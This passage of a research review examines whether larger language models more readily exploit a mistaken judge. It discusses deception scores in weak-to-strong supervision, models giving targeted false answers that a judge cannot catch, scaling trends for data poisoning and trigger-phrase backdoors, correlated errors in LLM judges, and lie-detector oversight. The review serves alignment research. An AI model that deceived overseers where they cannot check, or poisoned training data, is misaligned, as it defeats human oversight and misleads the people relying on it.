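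Faster learning could also make a judge's mistakes easier to remove from the training data, even though it lets a model pick them up quickly. If a reporter needs only 10,000 labels to learn honesty, its developers can tolerate an error rate somewhat below one in 10,000, but if it needs a billion, the error rate must be far lower. If larger models do learn from fewer examples, developers could train them on fewer labels and check each one much more carefully.

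Christiano and colleagues were looking for a training method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could construct a plausible failure, however rare. Their argument therefore doesn't predict that larger models will usually be human simulators, and they thought it plausible at first sight that ordinary training would produce a direct translator. The argument describes a way capability could make exploitation worse, and it takes experiments to find out whether this happens.

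### Strong models trained by weak ones

In *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (2024, revised 2025), Yang, Shen and colleagues looked for a related effect. They trained a weak model on correct human labels, had it label new data, and trained a stronger model on those labels. Earlier researchers had used this setup to study weak-to-strong generalization, in which the strong model ends up more accurate than its teacher. Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether the strong model would also behave well on cases the weak model understood and badly on cases the weak model didn't.

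The task was to pick the more harmless of two responses to a prompt. The first experiments used four sizes of GPT-2 and two OPT models, with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. Each model learned to score responses. These experiments used 4,000 examples for the initial training, 4,000 for the weak model to label and 4,000 for testing. Later experiments trained models to make the preferred response more probable, and added Mistral 7B, Llama 3 (8B and 70B) and Llama 3.1 8B.

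Yang and colleagues count a model as knowing a case if, after training on correct labels, it is at least 75% confident in the correct response. This divides the test cases into four regions:

| | Weak model knows | Weak model does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong model knows** | The weak model can notice errors | Errors here count as deception |
| **Strong model does not know** | Errors are likely, and the weak model can notice them | Errors should appear here first |

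To create a reason for the strong model to err, they gave it a second objective that conflicted with harmlessness. In the "explicit" version, the training loss on each example was

CE(M, W) + α · CE(M, 0) · [M < 0.5].

M is the strong model's confidence in the harmless response and W is the weak model's. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target, and the square bracket equals 1 when M is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The first term trains the strong model to agree with the weak one. The second pushes the strong model further towards the harmful response whenever it already prefers that response. α sets the strength of this push and was 0.5 in the main experiments. The "implicit" version instead added 4,000 examples that trained the model to be helpful, which sometimes conflicts with being harmless.

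The researchers also trained a reference model on the weak model's labels with no conflicting objective. Let E be the test cases that the reference model gets right and the conflicted model gets wrong. If K is the set of cases the strong model knows and U is the set the weak model doesn't know, the deception score is

DS = |E ∩ K ∩ U| / |E|.

For example, if the conflict makes 200 answers wrong, and 80 of these are on cases that only the strong model knows, the score is 0.4.

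The scores were typically around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. They rose as the capability gap between the two models widened. This held for both kinds of training and at confidence thresholds from 70 to 85%. Halving α lowered the scores. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared Llama 3 8B with the 70B version. After comparing Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B, they concluded that capability matters more than size, but they ran each experiment only once, so a difference between two similar models is weak evidence. In a small preliminary test with GPT-2 models, they replaced harmlessness with honesty, meaning that the model should decline unanswerable questions. They again found errors in the region that only the strong model knew.

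### More knowledge or a greater tendency to err

A stronger model's deception score could rise simply because there are more cases that only it knows. To check this, Yang and colleagues used GPT-2 Large as the weak model to train four stronger models under the explicit conflict, the most capable being Mistral 7B. Across these models, the deception score grew much faster than the share of all test cases that only the strong model knew. They concluded that greater knowledge explained little of the increase, and that stronger models were probably more prone to deceive weak ones about things the weak ones didn't know.

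I don't think the comparison can carry that conclusion.

It assumes that the errors would otherwise be spread evenly over the test set. But the strong model learned from the weak model's labels, so it should be least certain where the weak model was uncertain. A conflicting objective can change those answers most easily.

Suppose the weak model doesn't know 40% of the cases, and all the new errors fall at random among them. If the share of those cases that the strong model knows rises from a quarter to three quarters, the region that only it knows grows from 10% to 30% of the test set, and the deception score rises from 0.25 to 0.75. The score rises by 50 points and the region by only 20, although the strong model is no more inclined to err there than before. Both triple, so the comparison would be better evidence of a growing tendency if the score had also grown by a larger factor than the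 region.

One example from the paper, a prompt asking for ways to steal electricity, fits this explanation well. GPT-2 had a confidence of 0.43 in the harmless response, while Mistral 7B had a confidence of 0.99 after training on correct labels. When Mistral was trained on GPT-2's labels instead, its confidence was only 0.53, and adding the helpfulness examples lowered it to 0.30. Yang and colleagues count this as deception because Mistral can get the answer right when trained on correct labels. But the version trained on GPT-2's labels was close to undecided even without the helpfulness examples, so it didn't take much to change its answer.

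The explicit conflict also helps to determine where the errors fall, because its added term acts only on training examples the strong model already gets wrong. A model that learns from a weak teacher often goes wrong where the teacher's labels are wrong, so the term pushes towards harmful responses mainly in areas the teacher doesn't understand. The implicit conflict has no such term, so its results are more informative.

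In one experiment with the implicit conflict, the researchers removed every training example on which the weak model was less than 75% confident in the correct label. The strong model then trained only on cases its teacher understood, but this did not reliably reduce the deception score. Yang and colleagues infer that strong models have some deeper way of perceiving what their teachers don't know. A simpler possibility is that strong models don't perceive this, and that the cases a weak model finds hard may also be the ones on which a stronger model stays unsure after training only on easy examples. If so, the experiment doesn't support the premise that capable models are better at predicting a judge's mistakes.

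The scores were lower when the weak model taught a medium-sized model, which then taught Mistral. Either explanation fits this result, since a better teacher leaves fewer gaps to exploit and also gives better labels.

Another difficulty is that the deception score is a share of errors and doesn't reflect how many there are. If a conflict causes 500 new errors in one model, and 200 of them are on cases that the model knows but its teacher doesn't, the score is 0.4. If it causes ten in a stronger model, and six are on such cases, the score is 0.6. The stronger model looks more deceptive even though it makes far fewer errors that its teacher would miss.

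### Ignorance and false belief

The weak models in Yang and colleagues' experiments also differ from the fruit judge in the general argument, because they were often just unsure, whereas the judge was systematically wrong. The researchers classed a case as one the weak model doesn't know whenever its confidence in the correct response was below 75%, so the category combines near coin-tosses with firm beliefs in the wrong response. When the weak model is unsure, its labels give the strong model little reason to prefer either response, and the conflicting objective can determine which one it favors. The pressure to err then comes from the objective the researchers added, and the weak model's labels do little to counter it.

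They also tried removing the conflict. They compared strong models trained on weak labels with strong models trained on correct ones, and counted the errors that only the weakly supervised models made. Many of these errors were again on cases where only the strong model could have known the answer, and this pattern was stronger when the capability gap was wider. This is closer to the fruit experiment, because the weak model's labels are the only source of error. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the result is ambiguous. A strong model that had simply learned from wrong labels would produce the same pattern, whether or not it had learned anything about what its teacher knew.

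Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, separated uncertainty from false belief more carefully. They measured the share of the strong model's errors in which it was confidently wrong while the weak model's confidence was close to 50%. They tested four combinations of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on two datasets. Of the quantities they examined, the variance of the strong model's scores had the strongest association with these errors.

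The measure itself may produce part of that association, because a model whose confidence varies widely tends to make more of its errors confidently. Osooli and colleagues' definition also drops the requirement that the strong model could have known the right answer. A strong model that is sincerely and confidently mistaken therefore counts as deceptive whenever its teacher is unsure.

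## The case that the trend comes from general competence and from measurement

Yang and colleagues tried to separate what a stronger model knows from how inclined it is to err. The fruit experiment had no such check, so its trend could have appeared even if every policy had learned the same lesson from the mistaken judge. To give false answers about fruit and true ones about everything else, a policy has to understand each passage and learn an exception to its usual behaviour from a limited number of examples. Larger models tend to be better at both, whatever the judge believes.

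### The ceiling on the targeting score

Suppose two policies have learned the rule "answer wrongly on fruit" and always follow it. They differ only in their accuracy *a*, the fraction of passages they read correctly, which is 65% for one and 95% for the other.

If every question has a yes-or-no answer, each policy answers a fraction 1 − a of the ordinary questions falsely, because it misreads those passages. On a fruit question, it works out an answer and gives the opposite, which is false if it read the passage correctly and true by accident if it misread it. It therefore answers a fraction a of the fruit questions falsely, and its targeting score is a − (1 − a), or 2a − 1.

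Open questions work differently because they have many wrong answers. If a policy is asked which family the cherry tree belongs to, misreads the passage and then changes its answer, it is usually still wrong. Nearly all of its fruit answers are false, and its targeting score is about 1 − (1 − a), or a.

| Reading accuracy | Questions | False on fruit | False elsewhere | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
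| 65% | Yes or no | 65% | 35% | 0.30 |
| 95% | Yes or no | 95% | 5% | 0.90 |
| 65% | Open | about 100% | 35% | about 0.65 |
| 95% | Open | about 100% | 5% | about 0.95 |

The better reader scores up to three times as high, even though both policies follow the same rule equally well. The fruit experiment used both types of question, so the effect there was probably in between.

Real policies don't follow the rule perfectly. If a policy applies it to a fraction r of fruit questions and a fraction s of other questions, its targeting score is (r − s)(2a − 1) for yes-or-no questions and about (r − s)a for open ones. Only r − s measures how well the policy confines its falsehoods to fruit, but the raw score also depends on reading accuracy, a. A policy that targets its falsehoods less well can therefore score higher. On yes-or-no questions, a weak reader (a = 0.65) with an r − s of 0.9 scores 0.27,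 while a strong reader (a = 0.95) with an r − s of 0.5 scores 0.45.

Dividing each score by the policy's ceiling would fix this. The policies trained at an error share of 0 could be used to estimate a, since they learned only to answer truthfully. Hofstätter and colleagues reported the raw difference instead.

A similar problem affects their finding that larger models reaffirm their own falsehoods more often. They followed each answer with "Are you sure?" and forced the model to reply yes or no. The smaller models replied essentially at random. GPT-3.5 corrected falsehoods and reaffirmed truths when trained without fruit questions, and did the reverse when trained only on them. A model that can't handle the follow-up question can't show a preference either way, so the finding may only reflect which models understood the question.

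The ceiling doesn't explain everything, however. It is the same at every error share, but the smaller policies' scores changed a good deal with the error share. If anything, a low ceiling should shrink these changes, because it multiplies them by a small number. Something that depends on the number of examples must also be involved.

### Faster learning from few examples

Learning speed is the obvious possible explanation. Suppose a small policy needs 1,500 examples to learn any exception to its usual behaviour and a large one needs 400 (both numbers are invented). At an error share of 25%, training includes about 670 fruit questions, which is enough for the large policy but not for the small one. At 75% it includes about 2,010, which is enough for both. This is the reported pattern, and it would also appear if the exception had nothing to do with the judge's beliefs, such as answering fruit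 questions in capital letters.

There is good evidence that larger models more readily follow examples that contradict what they know, even when there is no judge. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) put labelled examples in a model's prompt, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and reversed a growing share of the labels. They scored the model's answers against the true labels, so a model that is normally 80% accurate should drop to 20% if it follows the reversed labels perfectly, by the same arithmetic as the yes-or-no ceiling.

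With all labels reversed, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%. Perfect reversal would have lowered it to 9.7%, so it fell about 84% of the way. Small models barely changed, and the GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing. The role of size is less clear than these results suggest, because Wei and colleagues class all the GPT-3 models as small based on their behavior, even though the largest has 175 billion parameters. Google's PaLM models are a better test because they differ only in size, and they showed a similar trend.

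*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also finds that small models fail to reverse their answers. Their predictions matched the reversed labels 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, about what guessing would give. The paper puts more weight on the rate at which predictions match both the true label and the reversed one. That rate was zero, but it would be zero for any model, because no prediction can match both when there are only two labels.

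The fruit policies learned from training rather than from examples in a prompt, so studies of corrupted training data are a closer comparison. Those studies have conflicting results on the effect of model size.

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), researchers planted 100 bad examples in the training data of models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model misclassified texts at more than twice the rate of the smallest model, and larger models needed fewer training iterations to reach the same error rate.

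Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a much larger test on 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which 0.5 to 2% taught an unwanted behaviour. One of their three datasets mixed extracts from books with hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, so the behaviour was tied to a subject, as in the fruit experiment. Larger models generally learned more of the unwanted behaviour, and after five passes through the data this trend was statistically significant for two of the datasets. In Google's Gemma 2 family, however, larger versions learned less. In an exploratory analysis, they found no sign that the effect of size depended on the share of bad examples, although the fruit result would suggest that it does.

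Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found no such advantage for larger models. They pretrained each model from scratch, and at every size about 250 planted documents were enough to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

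Souly and colleagues think their results agree with those of Bowen and colleagues. Their larger models saw over 20 times as much clean text, which they reason should have diluted the bad documents. If the attack still worked equally well, the larger models must have been more sensitive. But this only follows if clean text does dilute the bad documents, and their own experiments suggest it does so very little. The attack's success changed little when they halved or doubled the clean text for their two smallest models, or when they increased the clean data a hundredfold during fine-tuning.

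A better explanation may be that the models had different things to unlearn. A reversed label or a false answer about apples contradicts what a model has already learned, while a meaningless trigger phrase does not. Larger models may have an advantage only when they have to override something they learned earlier. Bowen and colleagues recount a second experiment from the 2023 study of instruction tuning that offers some support for this. It taught models to produce random text or repeat a phrase, and the two smaller models behaved alike while the largest was less affected. However, the experiment covered only three models and reported no error bars. If this explanation is right, the fruit task belongs with the reversed labels and should show a size trend.

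Two studies of pretraining data complicate this further. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) fits the damage from randomly corrupted text with the formula

Δ = C · ε^k,

where ε is the corrupted share of the text and Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts clean text. Both C and k increase with model size. The larger C means that larger models suffer more when a lot of the text is corrupt. But a larger k makes the damage shrink faster as ε falls, so below some share the larger model should suffer less, if the formula still holds there.

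*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) shows that faster learning can also remove a learned bias. Bias planted in the pretraining data affected models of different sizes about equally. After ordinary fine-tuning, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. A large fruit policy might likewise recover sooner if someone corrected the judge.

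Bowen and colleagues suggest testing whether the size trend is stronger for harmful behaviour than for benign behaviour. In the fruit experiment, this would mean teaching the same policies a harmless exception for fruit from the same numbers of examples. If the larger policies learned the harmless exception faster by the same margin, learning speed would be enough to explain why they need fewer of the judge's mistakes.

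### Mistakes that the policy and the judge already share

A policy can also agree with a mistaken judge without having learned anything from it. If people widely believe something false, the policy may pick it up from human writing, and so may the judge. The policy then answers falsely on the same questions the judge gets wrong, even without training on examples the judge got wrong.

This could easily produce a trend with size. In the TruthfulQA tests, Lin and colleagues found that the largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, which includes the fruit experiment's smaller policies, was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. When they asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version predicted seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on similarly worded questions that didn't involve misconceptions, so the wording doesn't explain the drop in truthfulness. The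 comparison is somewhat biased against the largest GPT-3, since Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the 817 questions because it got them wrong. But the trend also appeared in model families they had not used to select questions.

More recent work looks at whether models make the same mistakes as each other. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, since two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore use

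κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two unrelated models with the same accuracies. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that κ was higher among the more accurate models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance.

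Much newer models also fit the pattern of stronger models making more correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. They were right about 92% of the time on a standard test, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models. But in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), programs written by stronger models failed in more distinct ways than those written by weaker ones.

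These findings mostly concern models of similar ability. Hossain and colleagues also paired strong judges with weak ones, and the correlation between their errors was only 0.07. So if the policy improves while the judge stays the same, the two may share fewer mistakes. Shared misconceptions are more likely to produce a rising trend if the judge improves along with the policy, or if the judge is a person whose misconceptions are common in the training text.

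Popular misconceptions are an unlikely explanation for the fruit trend. Hofstätter and colleagues chose a subject with few popular myths, and the judge's mistakes came from flipped labels, not from human writing. The passages also contain the answers. Any remaining misconceptions would give the policies trained without fruit questions a targeting score above zero at an error share of 0. This baseline would matter much more in an experiment with human judges and their real mistakes.

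### Other differences between the policies

Several other features of the experiment could have made the trend look stronger or weaker than it was:

| Feature | Likely effect on the size trend |
|---|---|
| Different model families | Exaggerates it, because the larger models were also newer and better trained |
| Chat tuning of GPT-3.5 | Unclear |
| Supervised and reinforcement training | Exaggerates it, if GPT-3.5 got ready-made false answers while smaller policies had to produce their own |
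| A 7-billion-parameter judge as the measure of truth | More likely to hide part of it than to create it |
| Near-duplicate training items | Probably exaggerates it, because a small policy may memorize a few fruit facts instead of learning a rule that works on new questions |
| Choice of the checkpoint with the lowest test loss | Probably exaggerates it |
| A different fine-tuning method for the smallest model | Probably hides part of it |

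The last row refers to LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the full network. Hofstätter and colleagues used it for every model except GPT-Neo 350M, so training may have been able to change that model more than the others.

The choice of checkpoint matters because large models learn in fewer passes through the data. Picking the checkpoint with the lowest loss protects a large policy from any later overfitting. But the supervised runs lasted only five passes, and a small policy that is still improving when the run ends gets no extra training.

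Models from different families can behave very differently even at the same size. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty reward signals in reinforcement learning. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. Llama 3.1 8B's performance collapsed with only 30% reversed. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that random rewards noticeably improved a Qwen model's mathematics scores but had little effect on those of a similar-sized Llama model, or lowered them. The paper attributes such results to contamination, meaning the model had already seen test problems in earlier training. If two models of about the same size can respond so differently to the same wrong rewards, we can learn little about the effect of size by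 comparing GPT-Neo with GPT-3.5. Comparing the three GPT-Neo models would be more informative, although they cover only a narrow range of sizes.

Chat tuning could push the result either way. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out written instructions, made PaLM better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". The 8-billion-parameter version improved by 9.6 points and almost caught up with the untuned 62-billion-parameter version. But when all the labels were reversed, the tuned models' accuracy never fell below chance, while untuned PaLM's fell as low as 31%. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) showed that fine-tuning models on arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow reversed ones, and that this helped at every size. Chat tuning may therefore have made GPT-3.5 quicker to learn a new rule but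 also more likely to stick with true answers. That tendency probably matters less over hundreds of training updates than with a handful of examples in a prompt.

The accurate judge needs a more careful look, because the targeting score depends on it entirely. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how a judge's errors distort a measured rate. Let q₁ be the share of true answers that the judge marks as true, and q₀ the share of false answers that it marks as false. If a policy's real rate of false answers is F, the measured rate is

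(q₀ + q₁ − 1)F + (1 − q₁).

The targeting score subtracts one such rate from another. If the judge is equally reliable on fruit and other topics, the last term cancels and the score is multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1. With a q₁ of 0.9 and a q₀ of 0.7, a true score of 0.90 becomes 0.54, and one of 0.30 becomes 0.18. The ranking of policies stays the same, so these errors can't create a trend unless they depend on which policy the judge is rating.

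The accurate judge's errors probably vary with the model it is judging. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it shares some of their mistakes, and underrates more accurate ones, because it rejects correct answers that it would have got wrong. The accurate judge may therefore have missed some of GPT-Neo's falsehoods and rejected some of GPT-3.5's true answers. Both errors shrink the targeting score, so the effect on the trend depends on which was more common. The Llama 2 policy also started from the same model as the judge, and Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after controlling for accuracy.

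Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's. This effect would lower the larger policies' scores the most and hide part of the trend. It was probably weaker in the fruit experiment, since an answer that contradicts a short passage is easier to spot than a subtle error in a long solution.

Checking some answers by hand would settle the matter. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labelled answers are enough to estimate the corrected rate to within about five percentage points. Each policy would need its own sample because the judge's reliability may differ between policies.

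### Competence as part of the danger

Even if competence explains the whole trend, the trend could still matter in practice, because a more competent policy following the same rule can do more harm and be harder to catch. On a test in which half the questions are about fruit, the two policies from the yes-or-no example both tell the truth exactly half the time, but the mistaken judge approves 65% of the weaker policy's answers and 95% of the stronger one's. Someone who checked the ordinary questions would find that the weaker policy gets 35% of them wrong, and would have good reason to distrust it. The stronger policy gets only 5% of them wrong, so it looks reliable, even though it answers 95% of the fruit questions falsely.

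Whether a model's inclinations change as it grows still matters. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes inclination from ability when discussing earlier experiments in which newer models did better at deception tasks. The prompts in those experiments supplied the deceptive goal, so the improvement showed only greater ability. In the fruit experiment, the mistaken judge plays a similar role by rewarding the false answers.

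In practice, a model's inclination to deceive can also differ from its ability to do so. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested customer-service agents and found that how readily a model lies when it has an incentive is distinct from how well it deceives when told to. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), which used ordinary prompts that put no pressure on models to deceive, larger open models scored slightly lower on deception, though size accounted for only about a third of the variation. Neither study trained models against a mistaken judge, but they give little reason to assume that inclination grows with ability.

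The competence explanation can also be tested. If the ceiling produces most of the trend, the trend should flatten among models that read short passages almost perfectly, and dividing each score by its ceiling should remove most of it. If learning speed is responsible, larger policies should have the same speed advantage when learning harmless exceptions.

In the original experiment, Hofstätter and colleagues also added two correctly answered questions about other subjects to the prompts of policies trained only on fruit. Llama 2 7B's truthfulness rose from about 15% to 48%, but GPT-3.5's rose only from 13% to 27%. If larger models simply learned faster from any example, we would expect GPT-3.5's to have risen more. Perhaps GPT-3.5 had learned the false rule more firmly during training, or perhaps its chat tuning or training method made the difference. We can't tell from only two models that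 differ in so many ways.

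## The case that larger models copy a judge's mistakes less

Some experiments have found that larger models pick up fewer of a judge's mistakes, contrary to the premise of the explanations so far. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones. The larger the strong model was, the less often it repeated the weak model's errors.

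### Strong students and weak supervisors

Burns and colleagues had a small model (the supervisor) label data for a larger one (the student), as Yang and colleagues did in their later adaptation. The labels contained whatever mistakes a model of the supervisor's size makes. Burns and colleagues also trained each student on correct labels to measure its ceiling, meaning how well it could perform without the supervisor's mistakes.

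The supervisor plays the role of the mistaken judge, although it provides the student's training labels and never scores the student's own answers. The models' pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to ten million, but they all shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, which makes the comparison of sizes much cleaner than one between GPT-Neo, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

There were three kinds of task. One was a group of 22 language datasets turned into yes-or-no questions, including MultiRC, the source of the fruit experiment's ordinary questions. Another was chess puzzles, and the last was predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Burns and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

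(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 0, and one that the mistakes didn't affect at all would score 1.

On the language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors but sometimes more than 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. On the preference task, students usually recovered only about 10%.

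The students shared some of their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor noticeably more often than the supervisor was right, which is only possible if both sometimes gave the same wrong answer. But larger students agreed less, and the drop was especially large on questions the supervisor got wrong.

A student might avoid copying errors only because its training stopped before it had learned them. Burns and colleagues say the decline happens without early stopping, but their appendix describes early stopping for the language tasks. They stopped each of those runs based on how well the student matched the supervisor's labels on held-out questions, which should favour copying if anything. They did not stop early on chess or preferences, and larger students agreed less with their supervisors on those tasks too.

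### Fewer shared errors, but a larger loss

On a yes-or-no question, a student that disagrees with a mistaken supervisor is right, so its rate of agreement with the supervisor's errors equals its own error rate on those questions. Better knowledge could explain the entire decline in agreement, since larger models usually make fewer errors anyway. General competence confounds this result as much as it does the fruit trend, but in the opposite direction.

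To see how much the supervisor's mistakes affected a student, we need to compare the student with its own ceiling. Burns and colleagues give exact figures for this in a small experiment on image recognition. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled 56.6% of the images correctly. The students were two stronger vision models:

| | Weaker student | Stronger student |
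|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after training on correct labels | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| Accuracy after training on AlexNet's labels | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy lost | 3.0 points | 10.7 points |
| Share of the gap recovered | 57.8% | 41.5% |

The stronger student was more accurate in the end, but AlexNet's labels reduced its accuracy by more than three times as much as they reduced the weaker student's. Final accuracy shows how many errors a trained model will make, but this reduction is more informative about whether stronger models learn more from a judge's mistakes.

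The chess results were similar. Larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, and some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no training on puzzles. On the language tasks, larger students recovered a larger share, which is better evidence that they copied fewer of the mistakes. But the unrecovered part could still have grown in absolute terms, because the gap is also wider for larger students. If the gap widens from 10 to 30 points and the share recovered rises from 30% to 50%, the unrecovered part grows from 7 points to 15.

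When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment instead of training to the end would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on the preference task. Nobody could do this in practice, because finding the best moment requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues expect that a student trained this way on unlimited data would copy its supervisor perfectly. Large students may therefore have copied fewer errors partly because their training data was limited.

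A change to the training objective made students much more resistant. In place of the usual loss, which only measures how far the student is from the supervisor's label, Burns and colleagues used

(1 − α) · CE(student, supervisor's label) + α · CE(student, student's own verdict).

CE is again cross-entropy, and the student's own verdict is its current prediction rounded to a firm yes or no. The second term rewards the student for being confident in its own verdict, even when the supervisor disagrees. α rose gradually to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the typical share recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer errors. Smaller students did slightly worse than before, presumably because their own verdicts were less reliable. A large model's knowledge can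 evidently protect it from a bad supervisor, but how much depends on the training method.

### Mistakes with and without a pattern

Systematic mistakes are much easier to copy than random ones. Suppose a supervisor gets 25% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and its errors fall at random. On any kind of question, correct labels still outnumber wrong ones by three to one, so a student model that reproduces these proportions perfectly will always assign the correct answer a higher probability. Now suppose the supervisor makes the same number of errors by getting every question on one topic wrong. A student that fits these labels perfectly will give false answers on that topic.

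A student that doesn't memorize individual questions can copy a mistake only if it can pick out a group of questions that the supervisor gets wrong more often than right.

Burns and colleagues tested this in an appendix. They first used simple linear models, trained on a language model's internal representations of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features in these representations, while the student could use all of the supervisor's features and more. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly, mistakes included. It nearly did, and ended up little more accurate.

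They then replaced the labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. In another version, they added random errors to one supervisor's labels. The student's accuracy was close to the supervisor's own accuracy, so it had filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

Experiments with full language models flipped correct labels so that the error rate stayed the same but the errors fell on different questions, such as the longest, the shortest or a random selection. The students' performance varied greatly with the kind of error. Students learned errors on the longest questions much faster than they learned a weak model's natural errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

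In the most extreme test, the researchers made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt, which gave the supervisor's verdict and asked what the student thought. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. Even with the extra confidence term it was only 0.046, compared with around 0.8 on the original tasks. The students still had the same knowledge, but the added sentence made the supervisor's verdict easier to learn than the truth.

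This suggests a way to reconcile these results with the fruit experiment, where a single word such as "apple" was enough to predict that the judge would be wrong. That made the mistakes about as easy to learn as the errors on the longest questions. A small model's natural errors have no such marker. To predict them, a student would have to learn the particular ways a weaker network gets confused, which is hard to do from a few thousand examples. A larger model may learn an exception faster when a simple feature marks it, and otherwise fall back on its own knowledge, which is more often right than a smaller model's.

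The appendix supports only part of this. It shows that predictable errors are easier to copy, but Burns and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether larger students copy them more readily than smaller ones. The data-poisoning experiments give mixed evidence on that. Larger models learned the planted behavior more readily in Bowen and colleagues' tests, but not in Souly and colleagues' tests with a trigger phrase, which is about as predictable as a cue can be.

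A better test would train several sizes of model from one family, keeping the share of the judge's answers that are wrong fixed while making its mistakes harder to predict. The judge could first be wrong about all fruit, then only about fruit in long passages, then about a random selection of questions. If predictability explains the conflicting results, larger models should copy more of the mistakes than smaller ones when the judge is wrong about all fruit, and fewer when its mistakes are random.

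It would also help to know where human mistakes belong in such a series. Burns and colleagues expect them to be easier to copy than a weak model's errors. Pretraining on an enormous amount of human writing makes a language model very good at predicting what people will say, but doesn't specifically teach it to predict the errors of smaller models. Christiano and colleagues worried about this kind of human simulator, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be too optimistic because of it.

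### A labeller that lies can fool

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* is closer to commercial training because it uses a reward model and reinforcement learning. It also covers a much wider range of sizes than the fruit experiment, with Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of 0.6 to 32 billion.

Each training example gives the model background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer. In one example, a farm's log records that new irrigation units have improved efficiency by only 10%, far below the manufacturer's claim. The truthful answer gives the 10% figure, and the deceptive answer gives a figure of almost 50%.

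The lie detector works from the model's internal activations, and a cheaper labeller, which plausible lies can fool, handles any answer that it does not flag. The researchers simulated this labeller and the careful reviewer by assigning a reward of 2 to a lie that the detector misses, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a lie that the detector catches. The probability that the lie wins the comparison is then

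exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth)),

which is about 73% for a missed lie and 12% for a caught one. A reward model learns from these comparisons, and the policy trains against the reward model. The researchers adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every policy stayed at about the same KL divergence, 0.15, from its reference model.

The drop in undetected deception from 34% to 14% between the smallest and largest Llama models came with a detector that caught 99% of lies, which leaves the labeller few chances to be fooled. If the detector catches a share t of the lies, the lie wins in about 0.73(1 − t) + 0.12t of all comparisons:

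| Lies caught | Comparisons that the lie wins |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| 60% | 36% |
| 70% | 30% |
| 80% | 24% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 13% |

The researchers tested detection rates from 60% to 99% but never ran the fallible labeller alone. At every rate, the truthful answer won most comparisons. A policy therefore does best by being truthful unless it can tell which lies the detector will miss.

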